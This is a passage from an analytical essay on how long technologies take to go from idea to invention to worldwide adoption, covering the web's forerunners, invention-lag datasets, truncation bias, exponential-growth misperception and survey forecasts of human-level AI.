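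The proposal discusses Nelson and the hypertext research of the 1980s, but people seem to have drawn the direct connection from Bush to the web mostly afterwards. In October 1995, Berners-Lee told a symposium in Bush's honour that people were fairly proud of having built machines like the memex, and asked whether they knew what to do with the links, according to Elon University's excerpt of the talk. The resemblance was easy to see by then, but it doesn't show that the web would have come later if Bush had never written. Engelbart and Nelson might have started later, but Berners-Lee reached the idea of linked notes on his own, from a practical problem at work.

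AMIX and the web did come into contact, but too late to affect the web's design. On 22 January 1992, Whitaker, an editor at a futurist magazine, sent AMIX's description of itself to several mailing lists and individuals, including Berners-Lee at CERN. The web had already been public for months. The message is still on the web's historical server. A historian who knew only the two systems and their dates might easily have guessed that one influenced the other.

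Hayek's connection to the web's design is weaker still, since Berners-Lee's system had no prices. The clearest later connection is to Wikipedia, which was built on top of the web. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales has said that Hayek's essay was central to his thinking about how to run an encyclopedia that nobody could write alone. Google's engineers could have arrived at Vickrey's rule of charging the second price without reading him, because they wanted to stop advertisers from constantly adjusting their bids.

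The 45 years between Bush's idea and the web would help forecasters estimate how long such ideas take to mature if the idea had passed from person to person until someone built it. But if Berners-Lee would have built the web anyway, the interval mostly reflects how far back people looked for something similar.

### What the forerunners got right and wrong

The economist Robin Hanson, who estimated when the next growth mode might begin, spent part of his youth among these people. He left a physics degree at Chicago in 1984 to join what he calls the unpaid fringe of Nelson's group, and he remembers talking for countless hours with the people around Xanadu. In *My 'Misspent' Youth*, he concludes that people can, with some effort, see the outline of the future more clearly than newspaper pundits or cautious academics do. He also learned that this foresight is worth very little money, because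 knowing the general outline did not put anyone in the particular places at the particular times, with the right skills, where people got rich from the web.

Much of that outline was right. Lavoie and his colleagues expected that anyone would be able to publish, that a flood of nonsense would result, and that readers would need filters and reputations to deal with it. AMIX told its first sellers that buyers' comments would be a major sign of quality, years before online shops made customer reviews familiar. Its consulting service looks much like today's freelance websites.

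However, Hanson's evidence comes from one group whose best prediction came true. He says the group saw both the web and nanotechnology early. If by nanotechnology he means machines that assemble products atom by atom, which Drexler was predicting in the 1980s, nobody has built them yet.

Cowen saw the same work and drew the opposite conclusion. He recalls thinking that hyperlinks wouldn't add much because they improved reading, which people didn't value very much. It was a sensible economic argument, but it failed for the reason Walker had given about photocopiers. Cowen was judging a new product by how much people wanted the old one. People later used links for shopping, gossip, maps and many other things that nobody in 1990 would have called reading. His fellow blogger Alex Tabarrok, who attended some of Lavoie's first seminars, writes in Marginal Revolution's *The Hi-Tech Hayekians and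 the Cypherpunks* (2020) that it took him decades to realise how far ahead Lavoie was.

The clearest mistake Bush, Nelson and Lavoie made was to treat two-way links as central, since the web did without them. A reader of Professor Mistaken's article online sees no sign of the refutation unless Mistaken adds one. But search engines recovered part of what was lost. Google's original method for ranking pages relied on a record of which pages link to which, and its software built that record by reading a large part of the web and working backwards. Search engines would also have surprised Bush because he thought indexes were the problem and trails of links the solution, but most people now start from an index and only then follow links.

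The forerunners were right that people would buy information online in small pieces, but wrong to expect a price on every document. The web's pages were mostly free, and most attempts in the 1990s to charge a few cents per article failed. DeLong and Froomkin argue in *Speculative Micro* that information technology may be undermining the features of property and exchange that make markets work. A second copy of a report costs almost nothing. A buyer also can't judge the report without reading it, and then has less reason to pay. AMIX had partial solutions, such as summaries, comments and payment after evaluation. Some kinds of single items did sell later. Apple began selling songs for 99 cents each in 2003 and found plenty of buyers.

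AMIX is poor evidence either way, because its owner withdrew before the planned launch. Walker's website described it soon afterwards as "an idea yet untested". In a later post, Fourmilab (2021) blames the difficulty of explaining a product so far ahead of its time. Morningstar (2020), in *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets*, focuses more on what AMIX achieved. He led its engineers and believes it may have been the first system to run "smart contracts", agreements that software helps to carry out. He also compares moving data in those years to sipping maple syrup through a straw. Walker and Morningstar had worked for the project or defended it, so one would expect them to find that the world was not ready, but the slow modems and hourly charges do support them.

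### Why the simpler design won

A two-way link was easy in Bush's desk because one person owned both items. On a network, the linked pages may belong to different people. A two-way link then requires someone to tell the other owner about it, record it at both ends and correct both records whenever either page moves. Berners-Lee wanted people to be able to join up existing systems "without requiring any central control or coordination", which required one-way links. A writer needs only the address of the other page. If that page's owner deletes it, the link breaks, a problem readers still encounter.

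He also worried about how to get the system started, because earlier hypertext systems had been useful only for material written specially for them. His proposal included gateway programs that would present CERN's existing databases as if they were hypertext, so that the first users would find something worth reading. Copyright enforcement was of secondary importance at a laboratory that wanted to share its results, and he left out any accounting system. Nelson and Salin needed a way to handle payment, because paying authors was much of the point of their work.

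Restrictions on commercial use of the network made charging even harder. In the same period, a contributor to the mailing list Commercialization & Privatization of the Internet explained that AMIX could not operate over the internet because it was a commercial service, even though it needed a large pool of customers just to break even. The government funded much of the American network, and the network's rules excluded most business use. AMIX's customers had to dial in by modem using its own software, while physicists at CERN could reach colleagues abroad through connections their institutions already paid for. In Crawford's terms, the conditions for a free system were in place several years before those for a paid one.

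In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the web's software, so anyone could use it without a fee. A few weeks earlier, the University of Minnesota had announced that it would charge some users of Gopher, a rival system for finding documents that was then more popular. Many Gopher users moved to the web. The first widely popular graphical browser appeared the same year, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was due to cost.

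Another explanation gives less credit to the design. In software, early adoption tends to lead to more adoption, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* argues that ideas become much harder to withdraw once programmers have specified them formally. The computer file is one example. Nelson wanted a single field of linked data without boundaries between files, and files faced serious opposition until the mid-1980s, but hardly anyone now imagines computing without them. One-way links may have lasted for the same reason, because millions of pages already existed by the time people noticed what was missing.

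Lock-in explains why the web kept its early design better than it explains why the web got ahead. In 1990 the web had no users to lock in, and Xanadu had a thirty-year head start. But two people at CERN could start using Berners-Lee's system, and a third could join later without asking them. Some features he proposed never became common, including private notes on other people's pages and labels saying what each link meant.

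## Whether the wait between idea and technology has shortened

The web took 45 years counting from Bush's essay but under two counting from Berners-Lee's proposal, so one invention can't show whether waits are getting shorter. That requires timing many inventions by the same rule. Researchers have compiled lists of inventions to measure the foresight lag, the feasibility gap and the adoption lag, and some of these lists suggest that waits have shortened since the nineteenth century. But the lists can include only inventions that already exist, so they omit recent ideas that haven't yet been realized. This can make recent waits look short even if waits haven't changed.

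### From the first idea to important use

In *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for a committee of the US Congress, S. C. Gilfillan (1964) wanted to show that American patents, which then lasted 17 years, ran out before basic inventions made any money. He examined 19 inventions that had come into use in the 25 years before 1913 and that readers of Scientific American had voted among the most useful of the period.

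| From | To | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Someone first thinks of the invention | First working machine or patent | 176 |
| First working machine or patent | First practical use | 24 |
| First practical use | Commercial success | 14 |
| Commercial success | Important use | 12 |

These are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the 19 intervals together and taking the nineteenth root. A few very old ideas affect a geometric mean less than they affect an ordinary average. For example, waits of 10, 100 and 1,000 years have an ordinary average of 370 years but a geometric mean of 100.

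Gilfillan's 176-year figure is the closest measure here of a foresight lag, but it starts too early because he counted from when anybody first had the idea rather than from a clear description. For the helicopter, which he discussed separately, he went back to Leonardo da Vinci in about 1500 and suspected that the Chinese had a flying toy before that. He called the 176-year figure "very unreliable" and drew from it only the loose conclusion that people usually see the possibility of an invention long before anyone builds it.

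Gilfillan had more confidence in the later intervals, which add up to 50 years from the first serious work to important use. This is an adoption lag, although "important use" is a vague threshold. He checked the figure against three other lists he had made. For 75 inventions that became prominent between 1900 and 1930, the median time from a working model or patent to commercial success was 33 years. He compared this with the 24 years in his first list, but that interval ends at first practical use. The comparable figure in the first list is 38 years, so his lists agree better than he claimed. For marine inventions, the median was 90 years from the first plan to commercial success afloat, and important use took another nine years.

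All these inventions were successes, and Gilfillan describes them as "by no means average inventions, but the best". He thought they took a long time because they went in new directions and needed many smaller inventions first. Improvements to existing machines presumably take less time, so his averages are a poor guide to inventions in general.

The figures for the 19 inventions also don't show a trend, since all 19 come from one 25-year period. Gilfillan came closest to showing one with a list of 209 inventions that succeeded commercially between 1787 and 1935. Among those begun before 1900, the median time from serious work to commercial success was 37 years. For a more recent group, the mean was nine and a half years. Gilfillan thought the list's 1935 cutoff explained most of the drop, since an invention begun in 1920 could be included only if it succeeded within 15 years. He allowed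 that development might also have sped up a little. He doesn't make clear which inventions are in the recent group, but his explanation makes sense only if work on them began after 1900.

Any list of successful inventions that Gilfillan could have made would have left out the voice-operated writing machine, which he badly wanted. Someone seriously proposed one in 1892, and by 1916 an inventor named Flowers had a machine that could write a legible line. In 1964 Gilfillan believed that engineers could probably produce a practical version "rather shortly". A dictation program for personal computers went on sale in 1990, close to a century after the proposal, and its users had to pause after every word.

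### From possible to built

The largest study of the feasibility gap is by Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics. In 2026 he asked Claude, an AI model, when someone could first have built each of 190 inventions, and obtained dates for 166. Inventors had produced 90% of these within 50 years of when, by Claude's estimate, building them became straightforward. Thirty had an average gap of more than a century, and 29 of those appeared before 1900.

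Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* treats the main result as reassuring, because it means people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible. The inventions furthest behind their time include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed closely by the Jacquard loom and canning. All five date from the nineteenth century. The stethoscope is the easiest example to understand, because the first one was a rolled-up sheet of paper and the next was a wooden tube that a Roman carpenter could have made.

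Potter published his full prompt and the model's answer for every invention, so anyone can check the dates. Claude dated a light enough engine to about 1880 and the earliest feasible aeroplane flight to the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wrights flew. Counting from the petrol engines of 1885 gives a delay of 18 years. The agreement is only limited support for Claude's dates, because both estimates depend on the same well-known history of engines, and historians have studied most of the 166 inventions far less.

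The dates are still a model's judgements, made with hindsight. The gap starts when an invention became "straightforward", but a determined inventor might have managed it earlier with difficulty, and counting from that earlier date would lengthen the gap. The gap ends at a version that worked, however badly, so it excludes the years engineers spent making the invention useful. The list stops at about 1970, so it contains no evidence about the past half-century.

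The list shows a striking contrast between inventions from before and after 1900. Crawford would expect this, since he thinks waits shrink as more people do research and hear of each other's work sooner. Another explanation is that later inventions often rely on newer parts, which limits how late they can be. An invention that needs only wood could be two thousand years late, but one that needs a transistor, which dates from 1947, could be at most 23 years late on a list that ends in 1970. This limit rules out long gaps for many later devices, even if inventors became no quicker to notice what they could build.

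Long gaps continued where no new part was needed. Marginal Revolution had earlier described randomised clinical trials as an idea behind its time. A doctor needs little more than patients, two treatments and a coin to run one, but they became an accepted way of testing medicines only in the 1940s. A list made up mostly of machines would miss clinical trials because they are a method.

### From one country to the rest

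The best data are on the adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn count a technology as adopted when a country starts to use it in production, which is much earlier than the point at which the UKERC review counted it as widespread, a fifth of its peak use. Records often begin after adoption, so Comin and Hobijn estimate the date from the shape of the growth in use. In their model, use grows partly because the economy grows and partly because producers keep adding new versions of the technology. The boost from new versions fades roughly in proportion to 1/(*t* − *T*), where *t*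 is the current year and *T* is the year the country adopted the technology. Ten years after adoption, the boost is about five times as strong as it is after fifty. So if the use of steamships is levelling off in one country and still climbing steeply in another of similar income, the second country probably adopted them later.

In a fuller draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags were 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

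The draft gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35, based on 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. The researchers discarded the rest because the estimates were too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Differences between technologies accounted for about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

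Comin and Hobijn also found that the lag between a technology's appearance and its adoption shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later the technology appeared. The rate was nearly the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before computers. They point out that it can't continue for ever. Personal computers, which they and later researchers date to the 1970s, took only about 14 years to reach the average country. At 4.3 years per decade, the lag would have fallen to zero for technologies that appeared around 2006.

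Some of the trend may reflect the history of poorer countries more than technology itself. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The slowest tenth of countries took at least 171 years to adopt spinning machinery, which dates from 1779, and at least 65 to adopt the car, which dates from 1885. Both lags end in 1950. The samples for the two technologies contain different countries, but many places seem to have adopted several generations of technology together when they industrialised. A country that did this in 1950 has a lag for cars 106 years shorter than its lag for spinning machinery, because cars are 106 years newer.

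The trend in advanced economies is a better guide for forecasters interested in the countries that usually adopt technologies first, and the lag has shortened more slowly there. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and recent mobile networks. For each year later that a technology appeared, the lag was 1.22% shorter in developing economies and 0.68% shorter in advanced ones. Over a century, the first rate cuts the lag by about 70% and the second by about half.

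The kind of technology can affect the wait more than its date does. Fink and colleagues date the mobile phone, the personal computer and the electric car all to 1973. Phones and computers took an average of 14 years to reach a country, while electric cars took 37. Solar power, which they date to 1954, took 56 years, longer than the telephone had taken from 1876 and decades longer than the general trend would have predicted.

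### Using a technology a little or a lot

A country can start using a technology early and still use very little of it. Comin and Mestieri therefore also measured intensity of use, roughly how much of a technology a country uses once it has adopted it, after allowing for income. Countries outside a group of 17 rich, mostly Western ones averaged 47% of that group's intensity. The gap was wider for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago, so although poorer countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, they make comparatively less use of them.

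This limits how much the shorter lags show. The adoption lag has shortened a great deal if it is measured to a technology's first use in a country, but by less, and in some countries perhaps not at all, if it is measured to wide use by the population. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged.

Other results are more encouraging. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This is consistent with the widening gap in intensity, because countries can catch up faster while a technology spreads and still settle at different levels of use. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used cars only about a quarter as intensively as advanced ones, but matched or exceeded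 them on the three newest generations of mobile network. However, the network figures count people who live within range of a signal, many of whom may not own a suitable phone.

### Why recent waits look short

All these comparisons face the problem Gilfillan noticed in his list of 209 inventions. Long waits that began recently have not yet ended, so they are missing from the sample. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it can create a convincing trend toward shorter waits where none exists. If five ideas from 1900 and five from 1980 had the same true waits, a list compiled today could still show shorter waits for the 1980 group, because it would omit any that have not ended.

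| True wait (years) | Idea of 1900 arrives | Idea of 1980 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1910 | 1990 |
| 30 | 1930 | 2010 |
| 50 | 1950 | 2030 |
| 90 | 1990 | 2070 |
| 120 | 2020 | 2100 |

Counting only ideas that have already become working technologies can make the wait seem shorter when it hasn't changed. In a hypothetical example, five ideas from 1900 and five from 1980 have the same set of waits, averaging 60 years. By 2026, all five from 1900 have become technologies, but only the two fastest from 1980 have, after an average of 20 years. The wait therefore appears to have fallen by two-thirds. A researcher who repeats the study in 2030 will find that the average for 1980 has risen to 30 years, but it won't reach 60 until 2100, when the last idea becomes a technology.

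The foresight lag is the most exposed to this bias. Recent ideas have taken a few years or decades, compared with Gilfillan's 176 years, but any idea that someone first described in 1980 and that works today must have taken 46 years or less. The foresight lag may well have shortened, since far more people now do research, but these lists can't establish that it has.

We can estimate where the bias in the adoption lag begins. Comin and Hobijn's draft used data up to 2003 and required more than ten years of figures for each country. These studies date the internet from 1983, so a country that first went online in 1996 could not appear in the results, and the longest possible lag for the internet was about ten years. Comin and Mestieri drew on the same collection of data. The last column below applies the draft's rule to some of their technologies as a rough guide to the longest lag they could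 have found.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | 90% of countries in the sample within | Longest lag possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 130 | 171 | 214 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 92 | 117 |
| Car | 1885 | 36 | 65 | 108 |
| Oxygen steel furnace | 1950 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

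Most countries' lags for the telephone and the car fall well inside the limit, so truncation can't explain much of the drop from 130 years for spinning machinery to 36 for the car. For technologies from the 1970s onwards, the slower countries' lags are very close to the limit, and countries that adopted later still are missing from the data. The internet figures cover only 42 of the 139 countries.

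Even so, part of the recent drop is real. Nearly every country had mobile phones by the mid-2000s, little more than thirty years after their invention in 1973. Adding the missing countries would raise the mobile phone's average wait above 14 years, but almost certainly not to the car's 36.

The claim that adoption has sped up dramatically since 1990 is much weaker. Fink and colleagues report that lags for post-1990 technologies have fallen by 5.7% a year, about six times the earlier rate. That figure depends on three technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network, and each could use its predecessor's masts and customers. The data also end in 2023. If Fink and colleagues also needed more than ten years of figures after adoption, the longest lag they could have found was 12 years for the third generation, which dates from 2001, and four years for the fourth, which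 dates from 2009. The longest lags in their results are 12 years and four years. At least part of the acceleration is therefore probably due to the data allowing only shorter lags for newer technologies.

Potter's result is less vulnerable because he compares inventions by when they were made rather than by when they became possible. A device that was possible in 1800 but first made in 1950 would have qualified for his list with a gap of 150 years. Long gaps could therefore have appeared among inventions made after 1900, but only one was over a century.

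However, the number of things people could build has grown enormously, which can make long gaps seem rarer than they are. Suppose that half of all inventions appear ten years after they become possible and half appear after 120 years. If ten inventions became possible in 1800 and a hundred in 1910, then in 1920 inventors would produce five from the first group and fifty from the second. Only 9% of that year's inventions would have a long gap, although half of all inventions do. When new possibilities multiply faster than before, as they probably did during the industrial revolution, inventions with long gaps become a smaller share of those that appear each year. This could explain some of Potter's contrast, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how many devices became possible in each period.

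### Data that would settle the trend

A fair test would start from ideas instead of inventions. Researchers would list the technologies that people had clearly described by certain dates, such as 1900, 1940 and 1980, and trace what became of each. The list would have to include ideas that failed and ideas that have yet to be realized. They could then compare the groups over the same number of years. In the example above, two of the five ideas from 1900 had arrived within 46 years, and so had two of the five from 1980, so the false trend disappears.

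Medical researchers routinely do this with a method called survival analysis, because they often have to report on a treatment while many patients are still alive. They keep the unfinished cases, which statisticians call right-censored, and count each as lasting at least as long as it has so far, as the UKERC review did with the LED light. For the ideas of 1980, the calculation would show that 80% had still not become technologies after ten years, and 60% after thirty. It would give no figure beyond 46 years, because none of those ideas has been observed for longer.

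Old lists of hoped-for inventions would be a good source, since people chose the entries before anyone knew the outcome. Gilfillan's 1964 list included a machine that could read print, person-to-person television, a newspaper sent by radio and printed at home, and a cheap way to separate sea water into nearly all its constituents. Ray Kurzweil's company was selling a reading machine for blind people by the late 1970s, and video calls became common decades later. The home-printed newspaper never caught on, and nobody has yet made the sea-water process cheap on the scale he imagined. An average of completed waits would leave out these last two.

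One man's wishes are too few, and probably too peculiar, to measure a trend. Researchers would need similar lists from several decades, with ideas described in about the same detail. To measure the feasibility gap, several historians could date the same inventions independently, and they would have to include things that people could build today but haven't. For the adoption data, researchers would mainly need more years, records from the missing countries, and a threshold based on how many people use a technology.

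## Why human experience is a poor measure of technological time

Even with perfect data on past waits, a forecaster would have to imagine what another forty or fifty years will bring. People usually do this by looking back over a similar stretch of their own lives, which misleads them for two unrelated reasons. First, they greatly underestimate compound growth, as psychologists have found in experiments since the 1970s. Second, they count in calendar years, although researchers get much more done in some years than in others.

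### Underestimating compound growth

Suppose the number of calculations a computer can do for a dollar starts at 1 and doubles every two years. A straight line through the first two points, 1 and 2, rises by half a unit a year and reaches 21 after forty years. The true figure is 1,048,576, because the quantity has doubled 20 times. After four years the line is at 3 and the true figure is 4, so someone who expects the straight line gets little early warning of how far off it will be.

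Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested how people extend an exponential series. Participants saw an index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and estimated its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants guessed less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Adding the last increase, 93, each year would give 613.

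Timmers and Wagenaar describe these errors with a simple model in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series grows as *e*^(*bx*), people extend it as if it grew as (α*e*^(β*b*))^*x*, where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α raises or lowers their answers whatever the rate. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was usually 1 or slightly more. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person in effect notices one doubling in five. Over forty years, they would expect the computer to become 16 times better instead of a million times better.

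That last figure is a long extrapolation from a five-year experiment. The closest test over forty years is *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), in which most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line and so grossly underestimated the final balance.

People make a similar mistake with debts. In 1983 an American household survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, then to estimate the total they would pay and the interest rate this implied. The most common total was $1,200, which implies a true annual rate of about 35% rather than 20%, because the buyer repays part of the loan every month and on average owes only about half of it. The most common estimate of the rate was 18%. Fewer than 1% of people gave a rate that matched their own total, and over 99% of the wrong rates were too low, according to Stango and Zinman's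 early working paper *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, also showed that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less. This suggests that the error affects decisions people care about, not just answers to puzzles. But 18% was also close to what credit cards charged at the time, so many people may have repeated a familiar rate instead of calculating one. The bias also isn't universal. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and classed about a third of them as fully biased.

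How much people underestimate exponential growth depends on how the figures are shown. More data doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Changing the scale did help in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, in which 122 people extended epidemic curves during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their estimates were far too low on an ordinary scale but much closer on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

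Timmers and Wagenaar found another remedy, which was to invert the series so that it fell instead of rising. They showed students in Utrecht figures that fell by a constant percentage, and about a quarter of those who predicted a later value got it right. Other students estimated *when* the series would reach a certain level, and three-quarters of them said 1982 or earlier, where the correct answer was always 1980. People usually ask "when" about technologies too, so a forecaster may do better using the falling cost of a calculation than the rising number of calculations per dollar.

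Research on how people misjudge exponential growth doesn't help with a quantity that stops compounding. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that an S-curve may be the better model over the long run, which was also Modis's objection to Kurzweil. Someone who guesses low may expect growth to slow down, although Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend. Professional forecasters can also calculate growth in a spreadsheet instead of relying on intuition.

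Extrapolating a trend in a spreadsheet gives a date for a technology only if the forecaster knows how much of the quantity the technology requires. Because the quantity compounds, an error in that estimate changes the date less than one might expect. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it will reach a thousand times today's level in about 20 years and a million times in about 40. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only 20 years, provided the doubling continues.

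### Amara's remark

Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, said that people tend to overestimate the effects of technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His observation is often repeated, but its fame doesn't rest on any study.

An experiment from the pandemic shows one way the pattern could arise. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of known cases on each of the five days ending 21 March 2020. On average, their guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. A straight line drawn through the middle of an accelerating curve always has errors of this kind.

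But these people were recalling days they had just lived through. A forecast that extends the first two years of a trend in a straight line soon falls below the curve and stays there. The bias therefore explains the long-run underestimation in Amara's remark better than the short-run overestimation, for which hype seems a more likely cause.

Some individual cases fit Amara's remark and others contradict it. Walker expected Xanadu much too soon, as the remark suggests. Wilbur Wright made the opposite short-run mistake when he predicted that flight was fifty years away, then flew two years later. Optimists about fusion have been wrong for seventy years, which is longer than most people would call the short run. Amara didn't specify when the short run ends, so admirers of a disappointing technology can always say that it hasn't ended yet. They also tend to quote him about inventions that eventually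 succeeded. A proper test would collect early predictions about many technologies, including ones that failed, and check them all after, say, five years and again after thirty.

### How far ahead people place human-level AI

People may also fit their forecasts to their own lifespans. According to one cynical theory, futurists expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

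More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and so did people whose predicted dates had already passed. But the dates didn't cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths, as they would if the cynical theory were true. Many predictors expected to live to see AI, which is unsurprising because most adults can expect to live another 20 years.

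Twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is near enough to interest readers but far enough away that few people will check whether the prediction came true. The sample can't show whether forecasters picked it for this reason, and it includes only people who chose to publish a date. Surveys partly avoid this selection problem because they also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

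*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traces these surveys back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most thought human-level AI would take fifty years or more. The first two rows below come from that paper. The 2022 and 2023 rows come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, and the last row comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

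| Year of survey | Median date for human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2040 | 28 |
| 2016 | about 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The surveys reached different people, and the 2026 panel used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's date is also conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. Still, researchers have clearly not kept predicting "twenty years" since 1972.

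The numbers may not measure a settled belief. In 2016 the median forecast was 45 years for machines that outperform people at every task but about 120 years for machines that outperform them at every job, although the two questions were meant to be equivalent. In the 2023 survey, the answers to two similar questions differed by 69 years. Walsh's survey of the same period also contradicts Armstrong and Sotala on expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Walsh's two groups of experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing program gave 2039.

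The 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is what one would expect if respondents had assumed steady progress and then noticed that it was accelerating. Another 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that experts may still be assuming steady progress, since recent benchmark results imply that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a benchmark is a set of test questions, so experts could underestimate the scores and still be right about when AI will do most people's jobs. Sarma and colleagues also warn that developers' efforts to score well can make a benchmark unreliable, and that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years.

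Forecasters who use evidence well should move their forecast dates later about as often as earlier. If they expect to keep moving the dates earlier, they should make that change now. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier over the past five years, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it would be if the three methods were independent, because forecasters read each other's work.

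Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, estimates for general AI had fallen from about fifty years away to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The harder milestone had therefore moved about two years later, which a simple tendency to underestimate compound growth can't explain.

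### How much research a year contains

A forecaster who corrects for all this still has to decide what to count. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use, it increases sevenfold in fifty years. The next fifty years would contain seven times as many researcher-years (one person working for one year) as the last fifty. Researchers would match the total effort of the last fifty years in about 16 years.

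Changing the unit of time can reverse a comparison. The aeroplane took 93 years from Cayley's paper to the Wright Flyer, and the atomic bomb took seven from the discovery of fission, but the bomb took much longer when measured in person-years. On the generous assumption that fifty people worked full time on flight for all 93 years, the aeroplane took 4,650 person-years. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people at its peak, enough to supply that much labour in about 17 days. Most of these people were building and running factories, but even if only one in twenty was doing research, the researchers alone would have matched the aeroplane's total within a year.

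However, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen, so progress across the economy as a whole has been steadier per calendar year than per researcher-year since 1930. A forecaster who switched to researcher-years without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find would expect the next technology far too soon.

It is also hard to know whose work to include, because a count of researchers in the field would leave out the people whose results mattered most. For most of the aeroplane's 93 years, would-be aviators were waiting for a light engine, and most of the people who eventually made one were not trying to fly. The chemists who discovered fission weren't looking for a source of power.

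Counting experiments works better than counting years where progress comes from trial and error. When Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, he and his brother were building about one glider a year. At that rate, they would have tried only about fifty designs in that time. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a couple of months. The forecast might have been sensible at their earlier pace of learning, but they changed that pace within weeks.

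Many AI forecasters prefer to measure progress in computation. In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed respondents a chart of the computing used to train notable AI systems, which had been doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes less than six years, compared with forty years if doubling takes two years. Someone who in 2012 thought AI was "forty years of computing progress" away could have been right about the amount of computing needed but wrong about the date by more than thirty years.

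Some statistical models of AI's arrival use units like these in place of years. But a government that wants to know when to prepare needs a date, so the forecaster has to convert the units back into years. That requires a second forecast, of how fast companies will hire researchers or buy chips. If spending on computation kept doubling every few months, it would soon exceed what any company can afford. These units help only if the second forecast is easier than forecasting the date directly.

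### Where the calendar still matters

Some steps take a fixed amount of time however many people work on them. Clinical trials are the usual example, though only some of them fit. Pfizer's main COVID vaccine trial enrolled about 44,000 people and needed enough of them to catch the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. It produced a result in under four months, after 170 cases. A trial a tenth of the size would have taken over three years at the same rate of infection, so the larger effort saved time. But finding out whether the protection lasted five years would have taken five years with a trial of any size.

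Construction can limit research too. In 2006 the European Union, the United States, China and four other partners agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Under the schedule its managers announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the machine will not run on its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, until 2039. A thousand more physicists could analyse the results faster, but they would still have to wait for the machine. Physics alone does not determine how long construction takes, though. Fermi's team stacked the first fission reactor from graphite and uranium in less than three weeks, and faulty components have added to ITER's delays.

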